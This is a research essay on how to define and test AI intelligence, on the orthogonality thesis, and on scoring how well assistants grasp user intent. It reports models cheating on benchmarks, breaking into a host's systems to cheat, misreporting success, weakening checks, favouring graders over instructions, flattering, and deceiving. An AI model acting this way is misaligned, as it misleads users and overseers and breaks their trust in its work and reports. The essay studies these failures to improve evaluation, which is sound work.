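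The behaviour was still common in 2026. METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

Some of the other figures depend on whose intent counts. Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of real software faults, and the model judged that 63 per cent of the successful runs had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. This defeats the purpose of the benchmark, but a user with a broken program would usually be happy for the agent to find an existing fix. These runs may therefore show an agent serving the user described in the task rather than the tester who set it.

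Cheating also occurs in ordinary use, when agents are working for real users. The research group Transluce searched records of people working with coding agents for cases where the agent lied about whether a task had succeeded or weakened the checks on its work. In one large collection, it rated the misconduct as severe in nearly 2 per cent of sessions.

### Serving the principal for the reward

An assistant might also book the right flight only because it gets reward when the manager is satisfied. This assistant and one whose final goal is to serve the manager will make different bookings only when the reward goes to something the manager doesn't want.

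OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, created that situation for o3 in a study that Rogero summarises. They trained the model further on assumptions about what users and developers prefer and what the grading program rewards. When human instructions and the grader disagreed, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on. The assumptions were artificial, so the study doesn't show that o3 is helpful in everyday use only for the sake of a grade. It does show that a model's good conduct can depend on human instructions matching what the grader rewards, and that the two can later conflict.

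People often serve others for what they get in return. An architect may design an excellent house only for the fee, and the client has no reason to complain. This becomes risky when the client can't judge the work, or when the architect can get the fee without doing it. Such instrumental service is therefore good enough for the conduct view in the conditions a test covers, but it gives less assurance about other conditions.

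A model's behavior may also depend on what it thinks its instructions permit. Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat during training became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this effect. Rogero notes that why this works is not well understood, and that researchers have found gaps in the method. One possible explanation is that a model which cheats with permission is still doing what it was asked, so training doesn't teach it to act against its instructions.

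### Reading people in order to mislead them

An assistant needs much the same skill to please a manager as to help one. Rogero's report gives an early example, in which a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball. It learned to hover in front of the ball so that the human judging it thought it had succeeded. The claw had no model of people, and training had merely reinforced whatever earned approval. A system that understands what its judges notice and hope to hear could get approval the same way on purpose. METR expects versions of this wherever a person or a model does the grading, because convincing the judge that a response is good can earn a higher score than following the instructions.

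Flattery is a mild case of knowing what someone wants and not acting on it properly. A manager who asks for an opinion on a business plan wants an honest assessment and would also enjoy praise. An assistant that offers only praise has understood the manager but served the less important wish. If the tester then scores the assistant's conduct by asking how satisfied the manager was, flattery gets a high mark. A reference answer that records in advance what the manager wanted to learn would prevent this.

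Manipulation is a more ambitious use of the same knowledge. An adviser that can predict how the manager will react to each possible answer can choose one for its effect rather than its truth. The better the predictions, the less reliable the manager's approval is as a check. On the knowledge view, a con artist who understands the victim exactly deserves full marks for understanding, much as Burnell and colleagues count deception as a social skill. That score is correct if the test is meant to measure what a system can do, though it would seem perverse in a test of whether the system is good.

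### How to count a run in which the model cheated

Capability testers can't ignore conduct altogether. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, cheats successfully on 20 and fails the other 30. Its score is 70 per cent if the cheats count as successes, 50 per cent if they count as failures, and 62.5 per cent if the tester leaves them out. None of these figures clearly measures its capability, because the 20 cheating runs don't show whether it could have done those tasks honestly. METR excludes the successful cheats that it detects from its capability results. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's main set of software tasks more often than any public model tested in the same harness, and METR declined to treat the results as a robust measure of what the model could do.

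This is a problem for all three views, and it follows from defining capability as what a system can do when it tries. A system that is trying to fool the scorer isn't trying to do the task. Testers can close the loopholes and run the task again, without adding good conduct to the definition of capability.

A score for conduct would give o3's graphics program zero, the same mark as a system that can't program or one that misread the request. But o3 knew enough about programming to find the scorer's answer and stop its clock, and enough about the user to say that this wasn't what they had asked for. A measure of intelligence describes such a system better if it follows the knowledge view, with credit for the understanding and a separate score for the cheating. Anyone planning to use the system should read both scores.

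The knowledge view needs to require more than answering a question correctly afterwards. An assistant that recognises what the manager meant only when somebody asks has a weaker ability than one that keeps it in mind throughout the booking. The belief should at least be available to the system while it works.

Even then, the tester depends on the system to reveal what it believes, and as Barnett observes, a system that understands people may lie or stay silent. A low score for understanding is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because a system can't keep describing the manager's intentions correctly without knowing something about them.

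Supporters of the conduct view are right that a manager choosing an assistant should look at more than its score for understanding. If two assistants both book the cheap flight to Oregon against the manager's wishes, the one that understands the manager better is more dangerous, because it will also know how to word the confirmation so that the manager accepts it.

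## What the orthogonality thesis claims under each definition

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with an unwelcome goal, as in an assistant that understands its manager perfectly and still books the cheap flight to Oregon. The thesis makes a different claim under each view of what a measure of intelligence should include, so whether it is true depends partly on the definition.

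### Bostrom's thesis and Armstrong's defence

*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gave the thesis its usual form, in which an agent of almost any intelligence could have "more or less any final goal", at least in principle. By intelligence, Bostrom means something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A very intelligent machine could therefore want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi for ever. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

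David Hume thought that beliefs alone, even beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could recognize that counting sand is pointless and still continue, although many people feel that a sufficiently intelligent machine would stop. Bostrom uses Hume's theory to support the orthogonality thesis but does not depend on it. If some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. It might also be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs, or so alien that nothing inside it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

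Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the thesis concerns only skill at achieving goals, and the man could still be superb at arranging for all his operations to fall on Tuesdays.

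In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) concedes that the thesis is literally false, since some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal that is simple enough to work with and doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence. He prefers the term "efficiency" to "intelligence" because he is concerned with whether an agent can achieve its goals in general situations.

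One of Armstrong's arguments starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent that would need unlimited computing power. AIXI pursues whatever goal its reward measures. Suppose it has a goal G and tries to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G as effectively as possible. Anyone who thinks no efficient machine could have goal G must also think that AIXI would fail, as would a human society with a million years and enormous resources, which Armstrong finds extraordinary. But he assumes that the best possible machine for G would be very capable, which is close to what he is trying to show.

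His argument from Oracles is more convincing. An Oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If an AI of ordinary human ability with goal G could ask an Oracle what each possible action would lead to, and then pick the one that serves G best, the two together would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. So anyone who thinks superintelligence is compatible with only a few goals has to believe either that nobody could build an Oracle or that its predictions would somehow become unavailable to anyone with the wrong goal.

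### What follows under each view

On the exclusion view, the thesis needs no change. Bostrom's definition already takes the goal as given, and an assistant can use the same skill at searching for flights to find the cheapest ticket or the earliest arrival.

On the knowledge view, an agent also has to form correct beliefs about what its principal wants. "The manager means Maine" is a belief about the world, like "the plane leaves at nine", and an agent can use it for almost any purpose. An assistant that wants to serve the manager will use it to book the right flight. One that wants the low fare will use it to hide the mistake, and a competitor's spy will use it to find out where the customer lives. We can change the agent's final goal without changing the belief, so its score stays the same and the thesis still holds. Armstrong's Oracle could specialise in human intentions, and it would then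 be as useful to a fare-minimising assistant as to a loyal one.

Under the knowledge view, the thesis depends even less on Hume's claim that beliefs alone can't motivate than it does in Bostrom's original setting. Philosophers who think that beliefs can motivate usually have moral beliefs in mind, such as the belief that lying is wrong. The belief that the manager wants to go to Maine isn't a moral belief. It would lead to a booking only if combined with a belief that one should do what the manager wants, or a desire to do it, and the knowledge view requires neither.

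If intelligence includes working out what the principal wants, the orthogonality thesis has exceptions similar to Bostrom's. An agent whose final goal was to avoid learning what anyone wanted could not score well for long. An agent that cared only about sand might have no interest in people at first, but it would soon have a reason to take an interest if they started building on the beach.

On the conduct view, an agent counts as highly intelligent only if it understands its principal's intent and serves it. An agent that ignores the intent gets a low score, however well it plans, so the thesis fails by definition. Here is how three assistants that are equally good at planning would fare:

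| Assistant | Exclusion view | Knowledge view | Conduct view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to serve the manager but misreads them | High | Low | Low |
| Reads the manager well but pursues the low fare | High | High | Low |
| Reads the manager well and serves them | High | High | High |

Even then, the orthogonality thesis fails less completely than it seems to, because an agent can serve its principal as a means to another goal. A machine whose goal is to count grains of sand might serve its principal faithfully for years to get the resources for counting. To exclude that machine, the definition must require service for its own sake or in every possible situation, and no test can check either condition.

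Principals also want very different things. Armstrong's examples of human motivation include those of firefighters, religious saints, serial killers and people who enjoyed public executions. An agent that adopted its principal's wishes as its final goal would score highly on the conduct view whichever of these people it worked for. The view therefore excludes agents that are indifferent to their principal, but not agents that harm everyone else.

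### Renaming the dangerous agents

Under the conduct view, we would have to stop calling the assistant in the middle row of the table highly intelligent. The manager would still be in Oregon, though, and the assistant could do exactly the same things whatever score it got.

Bostrom anticipated this and chose a narrow meaning of intelligence because he wanted to work out what different systems would do. He warned that questions about whether their behaviour was rational or moral should not blind us to systems that fail those standards but are still very powerful. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, defend Legg and Hutter's definition on similar grounds. They say it measures "what matters for control", because when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one that is much better at achieving its goals will usually win.

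Anyone who prefers a richer meaning of "intelligent" can therefore restate the worry with Armstrong's word and say that a highly *efficient* agent could pursue goals that hurt people. Armstrong notes that the wording also affects how plausible the opposite view sounds. Many people would accept that all rational beings designed by humans would share a morality, but hardly anyone would accept that all superefficient algorithms would end up doing the same task.

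Loosemore, who blamed Legg and Hutter's definition for letting the maverick nanny count as brilliant, might reply that definitions influence what engineers try to build. If the most admired measure of intelligence rewarded good conduct, developers would have a reason to produce it. That is a fair point, but a separate, equally prominent score for conduct would give them the same reason without hiding how much a badly behaved system can do.

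### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence but object to an argument that uses it as a premise. The argument's other premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which could mean human extinction.

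Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. When people argue that a superintelligence would escape control, they imagine something with *general* intelligence, like ours but much greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If they are right, the argument doesn't establish its conclusion, because its main term changes meaning between the premises.

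If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and someone who grew up wanting only paperclips could reconsider and give up that goal. A superintelligence should be able to reflect on and revise its goals at least as well as we can.

If we mean instrumental intelligence throughout, the claim about control becomes doubtful. Programs already play Go better than any human, but they aren't dangerous because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take into account that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the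 war. A program that can consider more than the game, as the general considers more than the battle, should also be able to evaluate whether winning at Go is worthwhile.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program and list which thoughts it could have if the argument for existential risk from AI were right. It would think, "I can win if I pay the human a bribe", but never "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no good reason why it would have the first kind of thought but not the second.

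The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence, including reflection on goals, that doesn't serve some goal. A superintelligent paperclip maker could consider whether to preserve ecosystems instead, but it would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips that would result, and making paperclips would nearly always win.

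Häggström's exceptions are mostly bargains. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offer it $10^{17}$ paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maker will change its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

On forbidden thoughts, Häggström distinguishes between considering a thought and concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. In the same way, the Go program could consider whether killing all humans "has negative utility". If utility means games won, it will conclude that killing them does not. If utility means the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, it may well conclude that killing them does, and kill them anyway because its only goal is to win at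 Go.

This reply would fail if three contested philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels an agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that his reply is partly circular, since it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. Armstrong suggested to him a possible middle position, in which reflection leads superintelligent agents towards one of several possible goals, depending on where they start.

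Neither side discusses the thought that matters most here for a measure of goal inference, "My designers wanted me to win by playing well". This is a fact about people, which the program could know without any moral insight. A program that planned to win by bribery would need to know it to keep the bribe secret. Müller and Cannon come close to making this point when they remark that superintelligent instrumental ability would seem to require an understanding of agents and intentions.

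Müller and Cannon also ask whether any notion of intelligence is both general enough to make a machine dangerous and instrumental enough to leave its goals unchanged. They think none is, but intelligence as the knowledge view describes it seems a good candidate. It covers people as well as Go boards, so an agent that has it can foresee who might switch it off and why, and still want what it wanted before. Müller and Cannon would presumably answer that such an agent would go on to question its goal. Perhaps it would, but only something like the Tall Order could guarantee that its answer would be good for us.

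This dispute matters less than it may seem, because Müller and Cannon concede that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

### Judging goals and inferring them

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) question the definition itself, treating intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Anyone who defines it therefore has to decide which kinds of behaviour are desirable. They use "instrumentality thesis" for the common assumption that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has, and equate it with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

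The orthogonality thesis, which is about which agents could exist, is better kept separate from the instrumentality thesis, which is about what "intelligence" should mean. Someone can reject the instrumental definition and still believe that a powerful paperclip maximiser could be built.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence could instead include the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing. Agents with this ability would form their own views about the goals people assigned them, and might resist some of those goals. They argue that whether we want such machines or obedient ones is a question of values, and that the people the machines will affect should have a say in it.

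Judging a goal is different from inferring one. Suppose the manager wants to fly to Maine for a ten-minute conversation. An assistant that is good at inference will know that the manager means Maine rather than Oregon, and one with good judgement will see that a phone call would do. An assistant could have either ability without the other. It could identify the right destination without seeing that the trip is unnecessary, or it could argue well against a trip to Oregon that the manager never proposed.

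The two abilities also need different tests. The manager can confirm which city they meant, but their answer is much weaker evidence of whether the trip is worth making, especially if it affects other people. An agent that judges goals well will sometimes refuse to serve its principal, which may lower its score under the conduct view. The proposal in *Unsocial Intelligence* is therefore a fourth view of what intelligence includes, and it does not directly support the conduct view.

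This definition's effect on the orthogonality thesis depends on whether the agent has to act on its judgement. If reaching the right verdict is enough, the thesis can still be true, since an agent might agree that paperclips aren't worth destroying a planet for and make them anyway. (The Tall Order would prevent this.) If the agent also has to act on the verdict, the thesis is false by definition, as it is on the conduct view, but again the definition doesn't change the agents that fail to meet it.

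### Possible minds and likely ones

The thesis is about which agents are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects people. Readers often take the thesis to make a stronger claim. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* attributes this to the name, because many people understand "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

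The difference is easy to see with some invented numbers. Suppose that there are 100 AI systems, half of them more capable and half less:

| | Serve their principals | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| 50 less capable systems | 25 | 25 |
| 50 more capable systems | 45 | 5 |

Capability and service are positively correlated here, at about 0.44. But the five systems in the bottom corner are highly capable and indifferent to the principal, so the two are compatible, as the thesis implies. A designer would be right to expect a capable system to be helpful, but also to check whether it is an exception like these five.

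Writers on both sides have conflated the two claims. Everitt and colleagues correctly observe that high intelligence doesn't guarantee sensible goals, but add that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter", which is a prediction. Another forum post, *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who rejects what he calls the practical version of the thesis. He thinks anyone who accepts that version can't regard education and knowledge as ways to improve people morally. But education might improve most people and still leave a few highly educated people with terrible goals. That would count against the claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, but would be consistent with Bostrom's claim.

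In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) also distinguish two versions of the thesis by environment. In the strong version, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal in *every* environment, while the weak version requires only that almost any such pair be compatible in *some* environment.

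One argument against the strong version uses examples from game theory. Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this, so she treats it badly. If the AI could visibly rewrite its own goals so that it hated breaking promises, Alice would trust it, and it would do better even by its old goals. A more intelligent AI may see more of these opportunities, so its final goals will come to depend on its intelligence.

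How much an AI changes its goals depends on the competition. An AI that is much more powerful than everyone around it doesn't need to please anybody and can keep any goal. With a few strong rivals, it will probably make some changes. If there are so many equal rivals that the slightest disadvantage is fatal, it will have to give up nearly all its original goals, and the survivors may end up with much the same goals. The weak version of the thesis still holds because of the first case. Häggström could therefore co-write this paper and still defend the argument for existential risk a year later.

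Developers can retrain today's assistants, and customers can stop using them. A capable assistant that openly ignored its users might not last long, so the strong version could be false of commercial AI. But the mechanism Miller and colleagues describe works only if others can at least partly observe an agent's goals. They point out that an agent would do better still if it could fool others into thinking its goals had changed. A customer can see the booking and the polite confirmation, but not the assistant's final goal.

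### Human text and paying users

Bostrom suggests that one way to predict a machine's motives is from what it has inherited. A digital copy of a person's brain, for example, might keep that person's motives, though he warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Language models inherit from people less directly, by learning from human writing.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that they inherit enough for the orthogonality thesis not to apply to them. He starts from the number of possibilities an intelligent system faces. With about 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns in a game, chess has roughly $30^{60}$, or $4 \times 10^{88}$, possible sequences of moves. A 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take $10^{2000}$ forms. No computer could examine them all, so an intelligent system has to concentrate on the few that are relevant.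 In Heylighen's view, values determine what is relevant, and a system without them could not tell which possibilities to consider.

He adds that language models learn what is relevant from texts that already mix people's knowledge with their values. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production might suggest new materials and better machines, but it would never suggest using human flesh, because human writing makes that continuation very implausible. People then select the models they find most useful, which strengthens the tendency to give answers that satisfy users.

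Heylighen's argument about relevance is much better evidence that a capable system will *understand* human values than that it will share them. A modern chess program can't examine $10^{88}$ sequences either. It learns which positions tend to lead to a win and concentrates on those, so it is excellent at picking out what is relevant to a single, very narrow goal. Plans that involve people do require some knowledge of what people value, but con artists have that knowledge too.

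His argument about text is stronger, since a text predictor will seldom produce an answer that hardly anyone would write. But people also write crime novels, and Heylighen notes that a model's answers to different prompts can imply inconsistent values. Developers also train models to succeed at tasks, which can favour plans that few human authors would recommend, such as taking the answer from the scorer, as o3 did. Heylighen admits that selection by users favours sycophancy, and chatbots have encouraged some vulnerable people in their delusions.

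There is good evidence that language models understand intentions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that language models' moral understanding makes them much less prone to exploit badly specified goals. In a standard example of training gone wrong, a simple agent collects keys and ignores the chests. The paper notes that any current language model could explain why that is a mistake. But the ability to explain a mistake shows only knowledge, and o3 could also explain that its cheating went against the user's intention.

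It is less clear that the more capable of two language models will handle unstated intent better, since the results from AM-Bench and from Laban and colleagues' experiments suggest different answers.

The evidence on whether greater capability makes models behave better is mixed. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues that it doesn't, because language models are far more capable than those of three years earlier, but sycophancy, hallucination and unsafe use of tools remain concerns. A problem can persist while becoming rarer, though, and GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their authority. But the studies of reward hacking that Rogero compared show no steady decline in cheating as models improve. The exceptions to the general pattern were grouped by developer, so developers' training choices may matter more than capability.

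Researchers must measure capability and good conduct separately to find out how closely they go together. In the example of the 100 systems, the five capable but indifferent systems would count as less intelligent under the conduct view. The systems would be no safer, but every one still counted as highly intelligent would serve its principal.

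## How an evaluation could score understanding of intent

To score how well a system understands its principal, a tester needs a reference answer, which is a record of what the principal wanted. For the Portland errand it could be as short as "Maine". Testers get this record in four main ways, each with its own typical error:

| Source of the reference answer | How it works | Main error |
|---|---|---|
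| Hidden full specification | A writer records every requirement and shows the system only some of them | Fails good results that the writer didn't foresee |
| User simulator | A language model holds the specification and answers questions | Cooperates more than people do |
| Real user | A person brings a request of their own | Costs a lot and is hard to repeat |
| Approval after the fact | A person judges the finished work | Rewards work that looks good |

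### Specifications and simulators

A hidden specification gives every system the same target, but its writer seldom foresees every result the principal would accept. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service for an airline and a shop, passes an agent only if the company's database ends up exactly as the writer expected. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and then rate the service. Of the conversations that τ-bench had failed, the participants judged 70.6 per cent to be successes, and of those it had passed, they judged 33 per cent to be failures or only partial successes.

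Errors in the specification probably caused some of these disagreements, and later audits did find mistakes in this version of τ-bench. But the people could also be wrong, since someone who is only pretending to fly to Seattle has little reason to check the ticket. The two records often conflict, but we can't tell from the figures which is more reliable.

A user simulator also lets the agent ask questions, but most make the agent's job too easy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 31 simulators with people playing the user. As a simulator, GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for people, and only 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent for people. A person might write "Hi, I need help with a return" and wait, while a simulator often adds a full name, an email address and an order number. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in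 63.6 per cent of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators.

A simulator that volunteers missing details does the most harm in a test of whether the agent asks for them, because it fills the gap that the tester left on purpose. Ning and colleagues therefore told the simulator in iPrefBench to answer only what the agent asked. More elaborate instructions can make a simulator less realistic. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried a prompt based on their own findings on 50 tasks, some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

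A tester can't correct for an easy simulator by subtracting a fixed amount from an agent's score, because the error varies with task difficulty. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulators made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the simulator moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulators were also worse stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other people.

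Simulated users may distort agents' rankings less than their scores. If an easy simulator raises every agent's score by 14 points, their order stays the same. *MirrorBench* (2026) reports that an earlier study, SimulatorArena, found strong agreement between rankings from simulators and rankings from people, though only for mathematics tutoring and writing documents.

That agreement depends on the simulator treating every agent alike, which is hard to check. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in a simulator that was replaying real users' sessions, such as giving it a different goal or telling it to approve broken work or favour one agent. A good check on simulators should give the faulty versions lower scores. Checks from four earlier studies caught six, six, five and none of the ten faults, and none caught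 the favouritism. Even on the best of one study's scores, groups of simulators told to approve broken work beat groups of ordinary ones in about 99 of 100 comparisons.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own checks caught all ten faults, but this is less impressive because the same team chose them. Their best score for individual sessions separated real users from faulty simulations well, at 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it separated ordinary simulations from faulty ones much less well, at 0.62. Much of the score presumably reflects whether a user is simulated at all.

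They then tested six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator that ranked agents most accurately wasn't the one that best preserved each user's goals and requirements. Preserving these matters more for a test of understanding, because a simulator that doesn't retain the manager's choice of Maine will confirm the wrong ticket.

### Real users and their approval

Role-players in a study read what they want from a card. Real users have their own reasons for wanting it and can usually answer questions the card doesn't cover, but they are expensive. If two agents succeed about 65 per cent of the time, a tester who wants to detect a five-point difference between them needs roughly 730 conversations with each agent for that difference to be twice its standard error. The same manager can't supply all of these conversations, because someone who has had to explain "Maine" once will write it in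 the next request.

Recorded sessions are cheaper, but they show only how the user replied to the original agent, and a new agent may ask different questions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise in which testers use simulators for broad comparisons of agents, repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and report whether the ranking changes.

A person judging the finished work can recognise good results that nobody foresaw, but judges differ. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues found that expert graders agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. Using a language model as the judge introduces other errors. In the τ-bench study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 55 per cent of the scale higher than people did, and rated its success at the task slightly lower than they did.

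Approval also depends on how pleasant the work is to receive. Suppose a manager rates a hundred assistants, and each rating is the quality of the work plus the charm of the assistant. If quality and charm are unrelated, vary equally and are normally distributed, then on average half of the top-rated assistant's lead over the average assistant will come from charm. A developer who keeps selecting the top-rated version will get assistants that are more flattering as well as better at the work.

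The manager can write down what they want before seeing the assistant's work, and a tester can remove the assistant's covering message before anyone rates the work. If the task is to book a trip, a second rating after the trip also helps, because the manager then knows which city the flight went to.

### Mistaken, undecided and several principals

The one-word answer "Maine" assumes that there is one principal, who has made up their mind and has the facts right.

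Suppose the customer has cancelled, and the cancellation is in an inbox that the assistant can read but the manager hasn't opened. A ticket to Maine would match the manager's intent but be useless. The reference answer should record both the intent and the manager's false belief that the customer hasn't cancelled, and an assistant that mentions the cancellation before buying anything should get full marks. If the assistant can't read the inbox, it should get full marks for buying the ticket.

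iPrefBench includes a related difficulty in 13 of its 130 tasks, where the option the user prefers is unavailable. The agent has to notice, tell the user, and then choose a substitute the user would accept or stop. In another 10 tasks the user's habits have changed. The user's flight history might contain mostly window seats but only aisle seats in recent months, so an agent that goes by the most common choice will book the wrong one. In 11 more, the user's instruction contradicts an old habit and should override it.

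If a manager is undecided about a flight, the reference answer can be a trade-off between price and departure time. If the manager doesn't care about the airline, the reference answer should accept any airline. If the tester invented a preference, the assistant would lose marks for failing to guess one that didn't exist. Some preferences form only when a person sees the options. In those cases, the tester can score whether the assistant presented the options clearly, for example as "6 a.m. for $200 or noon for $600".

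Several principals may want incompatible things. For example, the manager wants a direct flight for $700, but the finance office allows only $500. The tester should record each wish separately, along with any rule that settles the conflict. If the assistant can look up the rule, finding it is part of the task. If no rule exists, no booking is correct, and the assistant should raise the conflict with the people involved. Averaging their wishes can be worse than choosing between them, because a noon flight suits neither a colleague who wants to leave at 6 a.m. nor one who wants to leave at 6 p.m.

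### Running the same task twice

Once the tester has a reference answer, they can write out the full errand: travel to Portland, Maine, on Thursday, arriving by 6 p.m., for at most $500. The tester then makes another version that omits one detail, such as the state, and keeps the harness, time limit and scoring the same. Huang and colleagues built AM-Bench from sets of versions like these, though the agents it tested got no replies to their questions.

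An assistant that fails to book the right flight even when told the city may just be bad at booking flights. The fairest test of how much leaving out a detail like the city hurts performance therefore uses only tasks that the system does reliably with complete instructions.

The way a tester chooses those tasks can distort the result. Imagine a system that has an even chance of success on every task, whether or not the instructions are complete. If the tester keeps only the tasks the system passed in one attempt with complete instructions, and uses that same attempt as its score, the system will score 100 per cent with complete instructions and about 50 per cent with incomplete ones. The gap comes entirely from how the tasks were selected, since the missing information has no effect on this system. A tester can avoid this by choosing the tasks from one set of runs and scoring both versions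 on new runs.

People should attempt both versions too, with the same message and files, to show whether the request itself is at fault.

### Asking what the system believes

An assistant that books a ticket to Oregon may know that the manager means Maine, much as o3 knew that users didn't want it to cheat. The tester therefore has to ask separately which place the assistant thinks the manager means. Just before the assistant buys a ticket, the tester can copy the session and ask the copy, while the original continues. Asking the original might alert it to a problem it hadn't noticed.

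The wording of the questions matters for the same reason. Asking "Does the manager mean Oregon or Maine?" reveals that there are two Portlands. It is better to ask "What do you think the manager wants, and what are you unsure about?" first, and only then ask for the probability of each city.

Probabilities also help to separate bad reasoning from bad luck. If an assistant gives Maine a probability $p$, the tester can record an error of

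$$(1-p)^2 \text{ if the answer is Maine}, \qquad p^2 \text{ if it is Oregon}.$$

In the earlier example, the evidence supported a probability of 0.56 for Maine. Over many errands like that one, an assistant that says 0.56 has an average squared error of 0.25, and one that says 0.98 has an average squared error of 0.42. Both book Maine every time, so an evaluation that checked only the tickets could not tell them apart.

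Comparing the belief with the booking gives four results:

| | Booked Maine | Booked Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Believed Maine | Understood the manager and served them | Understood the manager, but slipped or chose to do something else |
| Believed Oregon | Got the right ticket by accident | Misunderstood the manager |

The copy might work out the answer only because somebody asked. To check, the tester can move the Friday appointment to Oregon in another run and see whether the original assistant's booking changes. If the copy's answer changes but the booking doesn't, the assistant can work out the intent but isn't using it.

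### Charging for questions

The tester can then let the assistant ask questions, at a charge per question that the assistant knows in advance. Suppose again that a correct booking earns 100, a wrong one loses 200, and the probability of Maine is 0.5625 (the exact figure behind the rounded 0.56). Here are the average scores of three assistants at two different charges:

| Assistant | Charge of 10 | Charge of 150 |
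|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 90 | −50 |
| Never asks | −31 | −31 |
| Asks only when it is worth the charge | 90 | −31 |

With a single charge, the assistant that judges well looks exactly like one with a fixed habit. Two charges reveal which is which.

The charge should apply to each piece of information the assistant requests, so that it can't save money by putting ten questions in one message. Ning and colleagues count requests this way, and count repeated requests again. Some of the errands should also be fully specified, so that an assistant that asks by reflex is charged for unnecessary questions.

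### Which gaps a system could have filled

A wrong guess is worse evidence against the assistant if nobody could have guessed right. The tester should therefore label each gap in advance:

| Kind of gap | Example | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Can be inferred | The calendar shows a customer's address in Maine | Book Maine without asking |
| Can only be asked about | The calendar is empty and past trips are evenly split | Ask which city |
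| Can be neither inferred nor noticed | The company has banned an airline, but no document the assistant can read mentions it | None, so leave it out of the main score |

Every missing detail in iPrefBench is of one of the first two kinds. Claude Opus 5 met 76.3 per cent of the requirements it could infer and 51.3 per cent of those it had to ask about.

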